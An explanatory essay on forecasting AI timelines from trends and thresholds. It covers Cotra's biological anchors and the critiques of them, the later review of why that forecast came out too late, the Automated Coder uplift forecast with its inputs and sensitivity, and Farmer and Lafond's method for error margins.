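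Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gave a range that covers both. One of his methods counts the signals passed across the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each synapse passes on a signal roughly once every ten seconds to once a second. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, imitating them all takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to do what the brain does.

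By 2020, the fastest supercomputer could already run at over 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but nobody knew what program to run on it. Modern AI systems gain their abilities through training, in which a computer adjusts their internal numbers using an enormous set of examples. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system for a moment, and Moravec's threshold didn't include that computation.

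### Cotra's six hypotheses

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, tried to include training. Her milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a system using the techniques of 2020. For her three main hypotheses, she used the formula

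training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds of experience per example) × (number of examples).

Cotra based the first term on the brain. She took 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as her central estimate of the brain's computation and multiplied it by ten because she judged AI designs to be less efficient than biological ones. The number of examples depends on how many adjustable numbers, or parameters, the system has. She assumed about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, based on the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing AI systems, and then estimated the number of examples from measured trends in how much data larger systems need.

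The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, was her biggest source of uncertainty. It is the amount of experience a system needs to get one useful piece of feedback. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company might wait years to find out whether a decision was good. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and split the range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about one year. Her short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP corresponds to roughly 10¹⁶ × 32 × (3 × 10¹³ examples).

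She added three hypotheses that use biology in other ways. One uses the computation a brain performs from birth to about age 32, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Another uses all the computation in all animal brains since neurons evolved. She estimated this at 10⁴¹ FLOP by multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²¹ animals and 10⁴ FLOP per second for each, treating the average animal as a nematode worm. The last assumes that a system needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but has to learn over horizons of years.

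| Hypothesis | What it takes from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to about 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Size of the brain, feedback in seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Information in the genome, feedback in years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Size of the brain, feedback in hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Size of the brain, feedback in about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
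| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains in history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the hypotheses predicts | – | 10% |

*Training requirements with 2020 techniques, from Cotra.*

In a guide to the report, the research institute Epoch AI explains the last 10% as an allowance for the possibility that all the anchors are much too low. Even without this allowance, the medians span 13 orders of magnitude.

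Even an anchor that looks like a measurement can depend on judgement. The lifetime figure in the table is 10,000 times the 10²⁴ operations that a brain performs. Cotra raised the brain figure 1,000-fold, "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because AI systems already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. The rest of the increase came from ruling out low values. She reasoned that if training a transformative system cost little more than the largest training run of 2019, some company would probably have done it.

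She made no comparable reduction to the evolution figure, though she thought researchers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways. Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon figure, which seemed odd because the evolution hypothesis describes a less efficient way of learning. She also thought she might have undercounted evolution's computation. These judgements are reasonable, but someone else could have used the same biology and moved either figure a long way.

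Cotra turned the thresholds into dates by forecasting the largest training run anyone could afford. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she assumed this amount would double about every two and a half years. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, until it approached 1% of a large country's GDP.

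The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the total probability assigned to thresholds that a run affordable by that year would meet. If each hypothesis had one exact threshold, a run equivalent to 10³² FLOP with 2020 techniques would meet those of the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, giving a probability of 25%. Meeting the genome threshold at 10³⁴ would raise it to 35%, and meeting the medium-horizon threshold just above 3 × 10³⁴ would raise it to 65%. The 50% date therefore depends mainly on when the medium-horizon run becomes affordable. Cotra gave each hypothesis a wide range of thresholds, so her probability rose smoothly, from 10% by 2031 to 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

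### The objection that AI need not work like a brain

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* largely in response to Cotra's report. His general complaint about forecasts that graph only one of several unknown factors applies to it, but he also argues more specifically against taking a threshold from biology.

He starts with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thinks the same comparison looks more sensible for computation only because nobody knows how the brain uses its computation or how the first AGI will use its own. That ignorance is no reason to expect the two amounts to be similar.

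He then gives reasons to expect a difference. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a vast number of things in parallel, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, though the reverse isn't true in general, so some tasks that take a brain an enormous number of operations might take a computer few. He also argues that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Some of his readers dispute that figure, and even if it's right, it measures energy efficiency, which is little direct evidence of how many operations a thought requires.

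He thinks the mismatch is even greater for evolution, because natural selection has no foresight, while engineers can understand what they are doing and improve on it. As they learn more, the computation required to build AGI falls, so evolution's total was likely to be far too high. He says the same of training a brain-sized network on trillions of examples, because researchers will look for methods that need less computation and have decades to find them.

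Yudkowsky also argues that correcting the last forecaster's mistake doesn't fix the method. Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a brain. A later forecaster estimated what evolution used to design one, and Cotra estimated what it would take to train a network of similar size. In 1988, Moravec had little reason to think of training as a separate and enormous use of computation, because programmers mostly wrote an AI program and then ran it. If the relevant quantity has changed once, it could change again, and a wide range around an estimate of the wrong quantity won't help.

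One good reply from the dialogue's imagined Open Philanthropy representative is that the calculation might still set a soft upper limit, because a known method that needs this much computation would make AGI possible even if nobody found a better one. Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows whether the method would work with any amount of computation. He suspected that scaling up the design behind GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, would stop producing gains at about the level of a GPT-4. AI systems have since gone well beyond GPT-4, but developers also changed how they trained and used them, so this progress doesn't cleanly test his guess.

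The other reply is that he can't claim both that the estimate is uninformative and that it is too late. He accepts this and separates the two claims. He thinks the biological estimate by itself provides very little information about the date, and he expects AGI before 2050 for reasons unrelated to biology.

The argument shows that the brain's computation shouldn't be treated as the requirement, but not that the number is worthless. An aircraft designer can learn something about the energy needed to cross the Atlantic from the fuel a jet burns, even though an electric aircraft would use energy differently. How much the designer can learn depends on knowing why the two aircraft might differ and by how much, and we know little about either for brains and AI.

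### Bounding the date

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* but conceded much of the criticism. He agrees that nobody will build transformative AI by the brute-force process whose cost Cotra estimated, and that computation probably won't be the only obstacle. Developers might struggle to find suitable training data for some tasks, or a breakthrough might make the giant training run unnecessary.

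He contrasts this with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and estimate the most likely outcome. Cotra's method leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, so he uses it to judge which claims about the date would be surprising, rather than to find the most likely year. In the 2020s, AI systems would approach the size of the brain for the first time, and by 2060 developers could probably afford training runs as large as almost anyone thought necessary. They would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would be mildly surprised if they had still not succeeded, so he put the probability of success by 2060 at 50%. He put it at no less than 10% by 2036 and two in three by 2100.

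In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argues that most of Yudkowsky's critique targets assumptions about how people will develop transformative AI that the report explicitly does not make. He also responds to the claim that computation is as bad a proxy as power consumption. He would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI reliably improved with more of it, if systems using as much power as an insect had roughly insect-like abilities, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation meets conditions like these and power doesn't. This is a good answer because he identifies evidence that could distinguish the two proxies. It supports using computation as a proxy more strongly than it supports any particular threshold.

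Setting an upper limit on the threshold requires a weaker linking assumption than making a best guess. The forecaster has to believe only that some workable method will need no more computation than the limit, and that people will solve the remaining problems by the time that much is available. But the limit restricts only how late the milestone might come, because a method that needs less computation could bring it forward by any amount. Karnofsky also restricted the early side, writing that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%. The argument from plentiful computation supported this part of his position least, and many forecasters now expect AGI before 2036.

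### Alexander's assessment in 2022

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the dispute in February 2022 and changed several inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet. He gave the lifetime hypothesis more weight and long horizons none, cut the ceiling on spending to 0.1% of GDP, slowed the fall in computing prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of his changes pulled the date earlier and others pushed it later, so they partly cancelled out, and the small shift is weak evidence that the forecast was robust. He had not tested the effect of several inputs being wrong in the same direction.

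He found it suspicious that such different anchors gave similar dates, and that other forecasters also favoured the middle of the century. Yudkowsky had pointed to Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, and suggested that the adjustable inputs had let Cotra reach the expected answer. Alexander checked the law against a data set of past forecasts and found mixed evidence.

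Alexander also invented a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will do so when their ships are as big as the Moon. He extended the growth in ship lengths to a deliberately inaccurate figure for the Moon's size and got a date of 2052. Neither ship length nor the Moon's size had anything to do with what makes space travel possible, although the trend and the Moon were both real.

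Two considerations still persuaded Alexander to give Cotra's report more than zero weight, though it left him close to what he already believed. The first was a comparison of natural and human-made devices by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which found that nature usually did better by a limited factor. In Cotra's summary, human devices were typically 10 to 1,000 times worse in energy use and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost. The second was an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that new methods tend to appear once people have enough computing power to experiment with them. If both are right, one can roughly estimate the computation required from the brain, and the date from the supply of computation.

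### What happened to the forecast

In February 2026, Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* By then, he thought a median in the 2050s was far too late, and Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. He asked how a forecast with so many good assumptions could have missed by about twenty years.

Much of Cotra's forecast had held up. AI had kept improving as companies built larger data centres and trained larger systems, and her estimates for spending and the price of computation were close. But her estimate for algorithmic progress was too low. She had assumed that better methods would make computation about 30% more productive each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%, a tripling. Together with some smaller errors, such as ignoring the growing length of training runs, this meant that effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year instead of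 the expected 3.6-fold.

Cotra warned that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" of her model's four main components. Her main source found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because she expected progress on it to be harder than progress on a simple test. Alexander says later research found that algorithms instead improve fastest on hard problems at the frontier, where more of the possible gains remain.

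Her adjustment contributed less to the error than her choice of the AlexNet figure, which precisely measured progress on the wrong task. Halving every 16 months makes computation about 1.7 times as productive each year, far short of threefold. Using the figure unchanged would have corrected less than a third of the error, measured in doublings.

How far this moved the date depends on the model. In 2023, Davidson updated Cotra's model to let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures and got 2030, so the revised inputs together moved that model's date by 13 years. Alexander says correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close.

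A rough calculation supports him. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and Cotra's medium-horizon threshold was 3 × 10³⁴. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, it would reach that threshold in about 21 years. Correcting only the algorithmic estimate raises growth to about 8.3-fold a year and shortens the wait to about 12.5 years. Making all the corrections shortens it to about 11. On these figures, the algorithmic error accounts for about eight of the 9.5 years that the corrections remove. Cotra's own median was later than any of these dates, partly because she expected growth to slow as spending neared its ceiling.

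Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress failed, and some critics had identified the weakness in advance. She had spread her threshold over 13 factors of ten but given algorithmic progress almost no range. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong inputs, though his main objection concerned the price of computation. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said in 2022 that algorithms would probably improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the growth rates.

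In a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, one writer argued that Alexander had criticized the method too mildly. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, but one guess with no connection to reality can ruin the answer. Averaging several anchors helps only if the process that produced them is sound. The writer saw the evolution anchor as a sign that the process was unsound, because worms contribute most of the total and have no obvious bearing on how people will build AI.

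Alexander answers this kind of criticism by saying that the extreme anchors hardly matter, since keeping only the brain-sized system with a horizon of hours or days would leave the median almost unchanged. The reply compares this to an economist who forecasts normal growth by averaging in the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens. The extremes cancel out, but anyone who saw the calculation would doubt the rest of the forecast. This comparison is too harsh on the evolution anchor, which had only 10% of the weight and served mainly as a high estimate. The comparison would be a fair criticism of anyone who took the agreement between the anchors as evidence that the central one was right.

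The reply is more convincing about what has changed since 2020. Developers now let AI systems use much more computation while working on a problem, instead of relying only on larger training runs. The writer estimated that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had increased it about a hundredfold. If so, some recent progress came from a quantity Cotra's threshold didn't count, the sort of change Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander thinks this change is too small to explain the forecast's error. One commenter on the reply agreed, because extra computation at the time of use soon costs more than hiring a person.

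### Anchor, trend or neither

The projected trends in spending and hardware prices matched later data well, but the projected trend in algorithms did not. The anchor has not had a comparable test, because nobody has built transformative AI and so nobody knows how much computation it takes. Alexander notes that the corrected date of 2030 matches current opinion, but that opinion is also a forecast, and the event could still come much later. Even the actual date would be a weak test of the anchor, because growth is so fast. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a threshold 1,000 times higher would delay the milestone by only about three years, so an arrival in the early 2030s would fit many different anchors.

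The lowest thresholds are starting to be tested. If effective compute has grown at that rate since GPT-3, it passed the lifetime hypothesis's median of 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2025, and no AI has yet changed the world economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is evidence against the lifetime hypothesis, but it isn't decisive, because Cotra gave the hypothesis a wide range and a trained system takes time to produce economic growth.

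Alexander goes further and says that the anchor with a horizon of seconds is already ruled out, because AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours. That doesn't follow, because Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each piece of feedback in training, while the time horizons Alexander cites measure the length of the tasks a finished system can complete. A system might learn mainly from feedback that arrives within seconds and still manage tasks that take hours. Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis depends on this possibility, and success on longer tasks may even count in its favour.

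If current forecasts are any guide, Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but his reasons have held up less well. He expected researchers to need, or to find, a substantially different approach, while most of the progress so far has come from improving and enlarging the existing one. His objection to the anchor doesn't depend on that prediction. Even if Cotra's threshold turned out to be about right, we couldn't tell from the date of arrival alone whether this was because brains and AI systems need similar amounts of computation or because two unrelated numbers happened to be close.

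## Calculating the date and its margin of error

A forecaster who has a trend and a threshold can calculate the date with one line of arithmetic. The airline's forecaster could count doublings because the threshold was exactly two doublings away. Few thresholds are a whole number of doublings away, so a general formula is useful.

### The formula and what each error does to it

Suppose the proxy stands at P today and doubles every D months. After t months it will stand at P × 2^(t/D), and it reaches the threshold T when P × 2^(t/D) = T. Dividing both sides by P and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

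waiting time = D × log2(T / P).

The proxy has to grow by a factor of T / P. The logarithm converts that ratio into doublings (log2(8) is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8), and multiplying by the doubling time converts doublings into months. If the airliner needed 1,500 watt-hours per kilogram, six times today's 250, the wait would be about 2.6 doublings of 15 years each, or about 39 years.

An error in the threshold adds or removes a fixed number of doublings. If the true threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the proxy needs another 3.3 doublings, since log2(10) is about 3.3. That makes the date 13 months later if the proxy doubles every four months, 23 months later if it doubles every seven, and 50 years later for batteries. Overestimating the present value by a factor of ten has the same effect, because the number of doublings depends only on the ratio of the threshold to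 the present value.

An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. If the threshold is ten doublings away, a doubling time of four months gives a wait of 40 months, and one of seven months gives 70. The resulting error in the date grows with the distance to the threshold, whereas a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by 3.3 doublings at any distance. Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress could move her date by years in this way.

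When growth is fast, a badly justified threshold therefore seems harmless, as with Cotra's anchors, where changing the threshold by a factor of 1,000 moved the date by only about three years. But this holds only if the growth continues until the proxy reaches the higher threshold. If a proxy doubles every four months for two years and then only every two years, it reaches a threshold six doublings away after 24 months. Reaching one ten times higher takes another 80 months, rather than the 13 it would have taken at the earlier rate. A forecaster who dismisses the choice of threshold because growth is fast is relying on the trend to last longer, and should say why it will.

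The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last, and some formulas that model this reach infinity on a specific date.

### A worked case: the Automated Coder

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a forecast simple enough to redo by hand. It estimates when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. Its proxy is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. The group had previously used time horizons, but it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to AC. They thought they could estimate the level of uplift that corresponds to AC with much less uncertainty.

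The simple version of the model has three inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x at AC, and a doubling time of five months for "uplift minus one".

Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. If uplift minus one doubles every five months and the uplift reaches 2x in August 2026, then the uplift was 1.5x in March and 1.25x in October 2025, and it approaches 1x further back. If the whole uplift doubled instead, it would have been 1x in March and 0.5x in October, meaning that AI had halved the engineers' speed and slowed them even more before that.

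With one subtracted from both the threshold and the present value, the formula gives

waiting time = 5 × log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 5 × log2(19) = 21.2 months.

Counting from mid-August 2026, that is May 2028, the date the authors published. The other rows below change one input at a time.

| What changes | Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait in months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
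| Nothing | 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21.2 | May 2028 |
| Faster doubling | 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 14.9 | November 2027 |
| Higher threshold | 2x | 5 months | 32x | 24.8 | September 2028 |
| Lower present uplift | 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 32.8 | May 2029 |
| Higher present uplift | 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13.3 | September 2027 |

*Arithmetic from the formula, counted from mid-August 2026. Only the first date is the AI Futures Project's own.*

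Lowering the present uplift from 2x to 1.2x changes the date most. It cuts the uplift minus one from 1 to 0.2, a fivefold drop that adds 2.3 doublings, or nearly a year. As the present uplift gets closer to 1x, the wait grows without limit. The threshold matters much less. Even an AC that needed 200x would arrive in October 2029, if the growth lasted that long.

Errors in different inputs can also add up. A present uplift of 4x and a doubling time of 3.5 months give a date of May 2027, while a present uplift of 1.2x and a threshold of 32x give August 2029.

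### Where the inputs come from

Nobody has directly measured coding uplift inside an AI company, so Kokotajlo weighed several kinds of evidence. An experiment by METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, gave results near the bottom of his range. METR recruited 57 experienced open-source developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly determined whether the developer could use AI. Ten of the developers had taken part in an earlier experiment, which found that the AI tools of early 2025 made tasks take 19% longer. This time, those ten took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less.

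A job that takes 4% less time goes 1/0.96, or about 1.04, times as fast, and one that takes 18% less goes about 1.2 times as fast. The confidence intervals ran from 15% less time to 9% more for the newcomers, and from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference, in which case the formula gives no date.

METR thinks the true figures are probably higher, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI, and others refused to take part for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR called its data only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown. The model is also about people who work at AI companies and can use newer systems than these developers had.

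The high figure comes from a company's survey of its own staff. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially offered only to selected partners, Anthropic reported asking its technical staff how much more productive the model made them than having no AI at all. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. (A geometric mean multiplies the answers together and takes a root, so that one enormous answer counts for less than in an ordinary average.)

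Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the public knows almost nothing about the survey, including the wording of the question, and explains why the wording matters. An employee might estimate how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. That estimate would overstate the company's gain, because people use AI for some low-value jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood's preferred measure is how much faster all the employees would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off. Its low-confidence guess on that measure was 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering.

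Kokotajlo's figure of 2x is between the results of the experiment and the survey. He also considered researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x, which covered all AI research work and so probably understates the figure for coding alone.

Kokotajlo based his estimate of the doubling time on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or about 3.6 doublings at just under two months each. Lifland and colleagues got about 3.5 months after correcting for Mythos Preview being unusually capable for its release date. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

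The model's growth rate thus comes from surveys whose latest level Kokotajlo didn't accept. This can be consistent, because if employees always report three times the real gain, a twelvefold rise in their answers still means a twelvefold rise in the gain. The authors acknowledge that the argument fails if the exaggeration has been growing, which seems quite possible when the tools are improving fast and everyone at the company is talking about them.

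Subtracting one from the uplift also changes the date. With the corrected survey growth, uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months and reaches AC in November 2027. If we instead assume that the whole uplift grows exponentially, the same survey answers imply that it doubles about every 7.5 months and reaches 20x in September 2028. We have a good reason to subtract one, but two surveys are too few to tell which curve is right.

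Another survey suggests slower growth. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, which means uplift minus one doubled about every seven months. That rate would move the Automated Coder to January 2029. But the same people forecast only 2.5x for March 2027. At that slower rate, uplift minus one would double about every 20 months, and the Automated Coder would arrive in late 2033. These dates show how much the original forecast depends on the choice of survey, but they are no substitute for it, because the value of someone's work isn't the same as coding speed and METR suspects that the answers are too high.

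The threshold of 20x is also a judgement, since no company has reached AC. The group's full model gives a median of 32x, but the forecast uses a lower figure because that model doesn't allow for using AIs on coding tasks that they do less efficiently than people. The table shows that this adjustment changes the date by only three or four months, so it matters less than the forecast's other problems.

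### How the error grows with distance

Trying different inputs shows how far a date can move, but not how likely each movement is. When a proxy has a long record, a forecaster can estimate that likelihood from how irregular its past growth has been. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) develops a method for doing this with the cost of a technology and tests it on 53 technologies, including transistors and beer.

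The usual way to extrapolate an exponential trend is to plot the logarithm of the cost against time and draw the best straight line. That treats an unusual year as a temporary departure from the line. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, and μ is the drift, the average change in y per year, which is negative if the cost is falling. The last term, n(t), is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks last in this model, so if a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price rather than from the old trend line.

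To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster starts from the latest cost and adds τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. The result can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, and since each contributes K² to the expected squared error, they contribute K² × τ in all. The estimate of the drift is also slightly wrong, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year. The squared error in the drift is K²/m on average, so after τ years it has grown to K² × τ²/m. Together they give

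expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The full formula multiplies this by (m − 1)/(m − 3) because the forecaster also has to estimate K, but this factor matters only when the record is short. At short distances, most of the error comes from the shocks and grows with the square root of the distance, so looking four times as far ahead roughly doubles it. The shocks and the mistake in the estimated drift contribute equally when the forecast distance equals the length of the record. Beyond that, the drift mistake contributes more, and the total error grows almost in proportion to the distance.

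Farmer and Lafond backtested the formula. Starting from each year in the record, they used only six years of data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Across more than 6,000 forecasts, errors grew the further ahead they forecast, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Changes in cost tended to persist from one year to the next, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this.

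The price of solar panels, for example, had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years, with μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15, and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. The basic formula gives a squared error of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, so the typical error is the square root, 0.76. The correction for persistence raises it to 1.03. Because the scale is logarithmic, that is a factor of 2.8 in either direction, and a range of one standard deviation runs from about $0.05 to $0.42. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, compared with just over 1% without the correction.

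The same calculation can put a margin of error on a date. Suppose the milestone is a price of $0.15 per watt. On these figures, the chance that the price is at or below that level reaches 16% in about 2023, 50% in 2030 and 84% in about 2047. The range extends about 17 years after 2030 but only about 7 years before it, because the error in the price forecast grows over time, so a single plus-or-minus figure around 2030 would be misleading.

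Fast growth reduces the dating error from yearly shocks less than it reduces the error from a wrong threshold. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, roughly in proportion, though they knew of no reason to expect this in advance. On the line they fitted, a typical yearly shock equals at least nine months of progress, however fast the technology is improving. A fast trend reaches a given threshold sooner, so errors have less time to build up, but a five-year forecast for a fast technology isn't much more precise, in years, than one for a slow technology.

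This method can't supply a margin of error for the uplift model because the formula requires at least four recorded changes, and Anthropic's surveys provide only one, the rise from 1.25x to 4x. Any range around May 2028 has to come from judgement.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

The standard confidence interval around a fitted trend covers the error in measuring it, assuming the trend continues. It doesn't include the chance that the trend breaks, or that the linking assumption is false and the proxy reaches the threshold without the milestone happening.

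Farmer and Lafond account for broken trends better than most, because some of the trends in their historical data did break and contributed to the errors they measured. But they dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because these showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Leaving these out was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster with ten good years of data on a new technology doesn't yet know whether it will keep improving, as solar panels did, or stop, as nuclear power did.

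A good fit is also weak evidence of what keeps a trend going. A follow-up paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compares Moore's law in its general form, where costs fall by a steady percentage each year, with Wright's law, where they fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. While production grows exponentially, the two laws give similar forecasts, and the record makes it hard to tell which is right. If manufacturers then stopped expanding production, Moore's law would predict that costs would keep falling at the old rate, while Wright's law would predict a slowdown. An interval fitted to the years of steady expansion does not account for this possible slowdown.

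More data on the proxy can narrow the fitting error, but it doesn't make the linking assumption more reliable. For example, a perfect forecast of panel prices could still give the wrong date for solar electricity replacing coal. As Farmer and Lafond point out, the other costs of a solar installation have fallen more slowly than panel prices, and the cost of storage will matter more as solar supplies a larger share of electricity.

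Forecasters have to make their own estimates of how likely the trend is to break and how likely the link between the proxy and the milestone is to be false. These probabilities can completely change the late end of a forecast. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance that the link is false can't use the trend to find a date by which the milestone is 90% likely, because even a trend that is certain to reach its threshold accounts for only 80%.

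The AI Futures Project's overall forecasts for the Automated Coder, which combine the models with each author's judgement, differ most at the late end.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

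*Forecasts published in August 2026 by Lifland and colleagues.*

Lifland's 90% date is about 40 years after his median, and moderate changes to the three inputs can't produce such a gap. Even with a present uplift of 1.2x, a threshold of 32x and a doubling time of a full year, the formula gives 2033. He lengthened his forecast to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data. All three forecasters also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates exclude the possibility that a government ban or an agreement between companies to slow down would break the trend.

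Surprises can bring a date forward as well. In November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week investigation that four of its researchers carried out at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that the company was making progress very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. That is a much bigger effect than a coding uplift of 1.7x, because progress also depends on computing power. On Redwood Research's rough formula, employees would have to do everything about four times as fast to speed up progress that much.

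Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the full model, the most aggressive of the three. The input ranges may have been too narrow, the model's structure may have been wrong, or METR's estimate may be too high. METR said it would not be surprised if the true total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders have little way to tell which explanation is right.

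## How arbitrary choices produce precise dates

An online parody of AI forecasting offers three new ways to date AGI. The first uses the number of applicants to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The parody argues that even when machines can do every other job, people won't trust them to check their own values, so displaced workers will move into AI safety. It predicts that within three years of AGI, 10% of humanity, or 800 million people, will work in safety, and that all of them will have to apply to MATS first. MATS had 3,000 applicants in early 2025, and the number doubles about every 12 months. At that rate it should reach 800 million in 2042, which dates AGI to 2039.

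The arithmetic is almost right. Growing from 3,000 to 800 million takes 18 doublings, so MATS would reach that size in early 2043, which puts AGI in early 2040. The 10% figure is made up, but changing it has little effect on the date. If only 1% of humanity retrained, MATS would need 3.3 fewer doublings, and the estimated date for AGI would be about three years earlier. Any share between one person in 10,000 and everyone on Earth gives a date between 2030 and 2043, a range that includes many serious forecasts.

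Another of the parody's methods uses the release dates of OpenAI's numbered models since GPT-4, leaving out GPT-4.1 because the author didn't know what to do about its release after GPT-4.5. The gaps between releases have shrunk, and a curve fitted to them predicts a new model every day by September 2032 and every second by 2048. The singularity, which the author takes to be the moment of fastest technological change, presumably falls in between.

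The last method tracks how often English books use the word "apocalypse". The author assumes people would talk about little else if AGI caused one, so the threshold is the peak frequency of the word "war", which was 0.048% of all words in 1943. "Apocalypse" is projected to reach that level in 2139, about a century later than the other dates. The author suggests that the apocalypse may come with less than a year's warning, too suddenly to show in annual figures, and so treats the late date as evidence that AI will take off fast.

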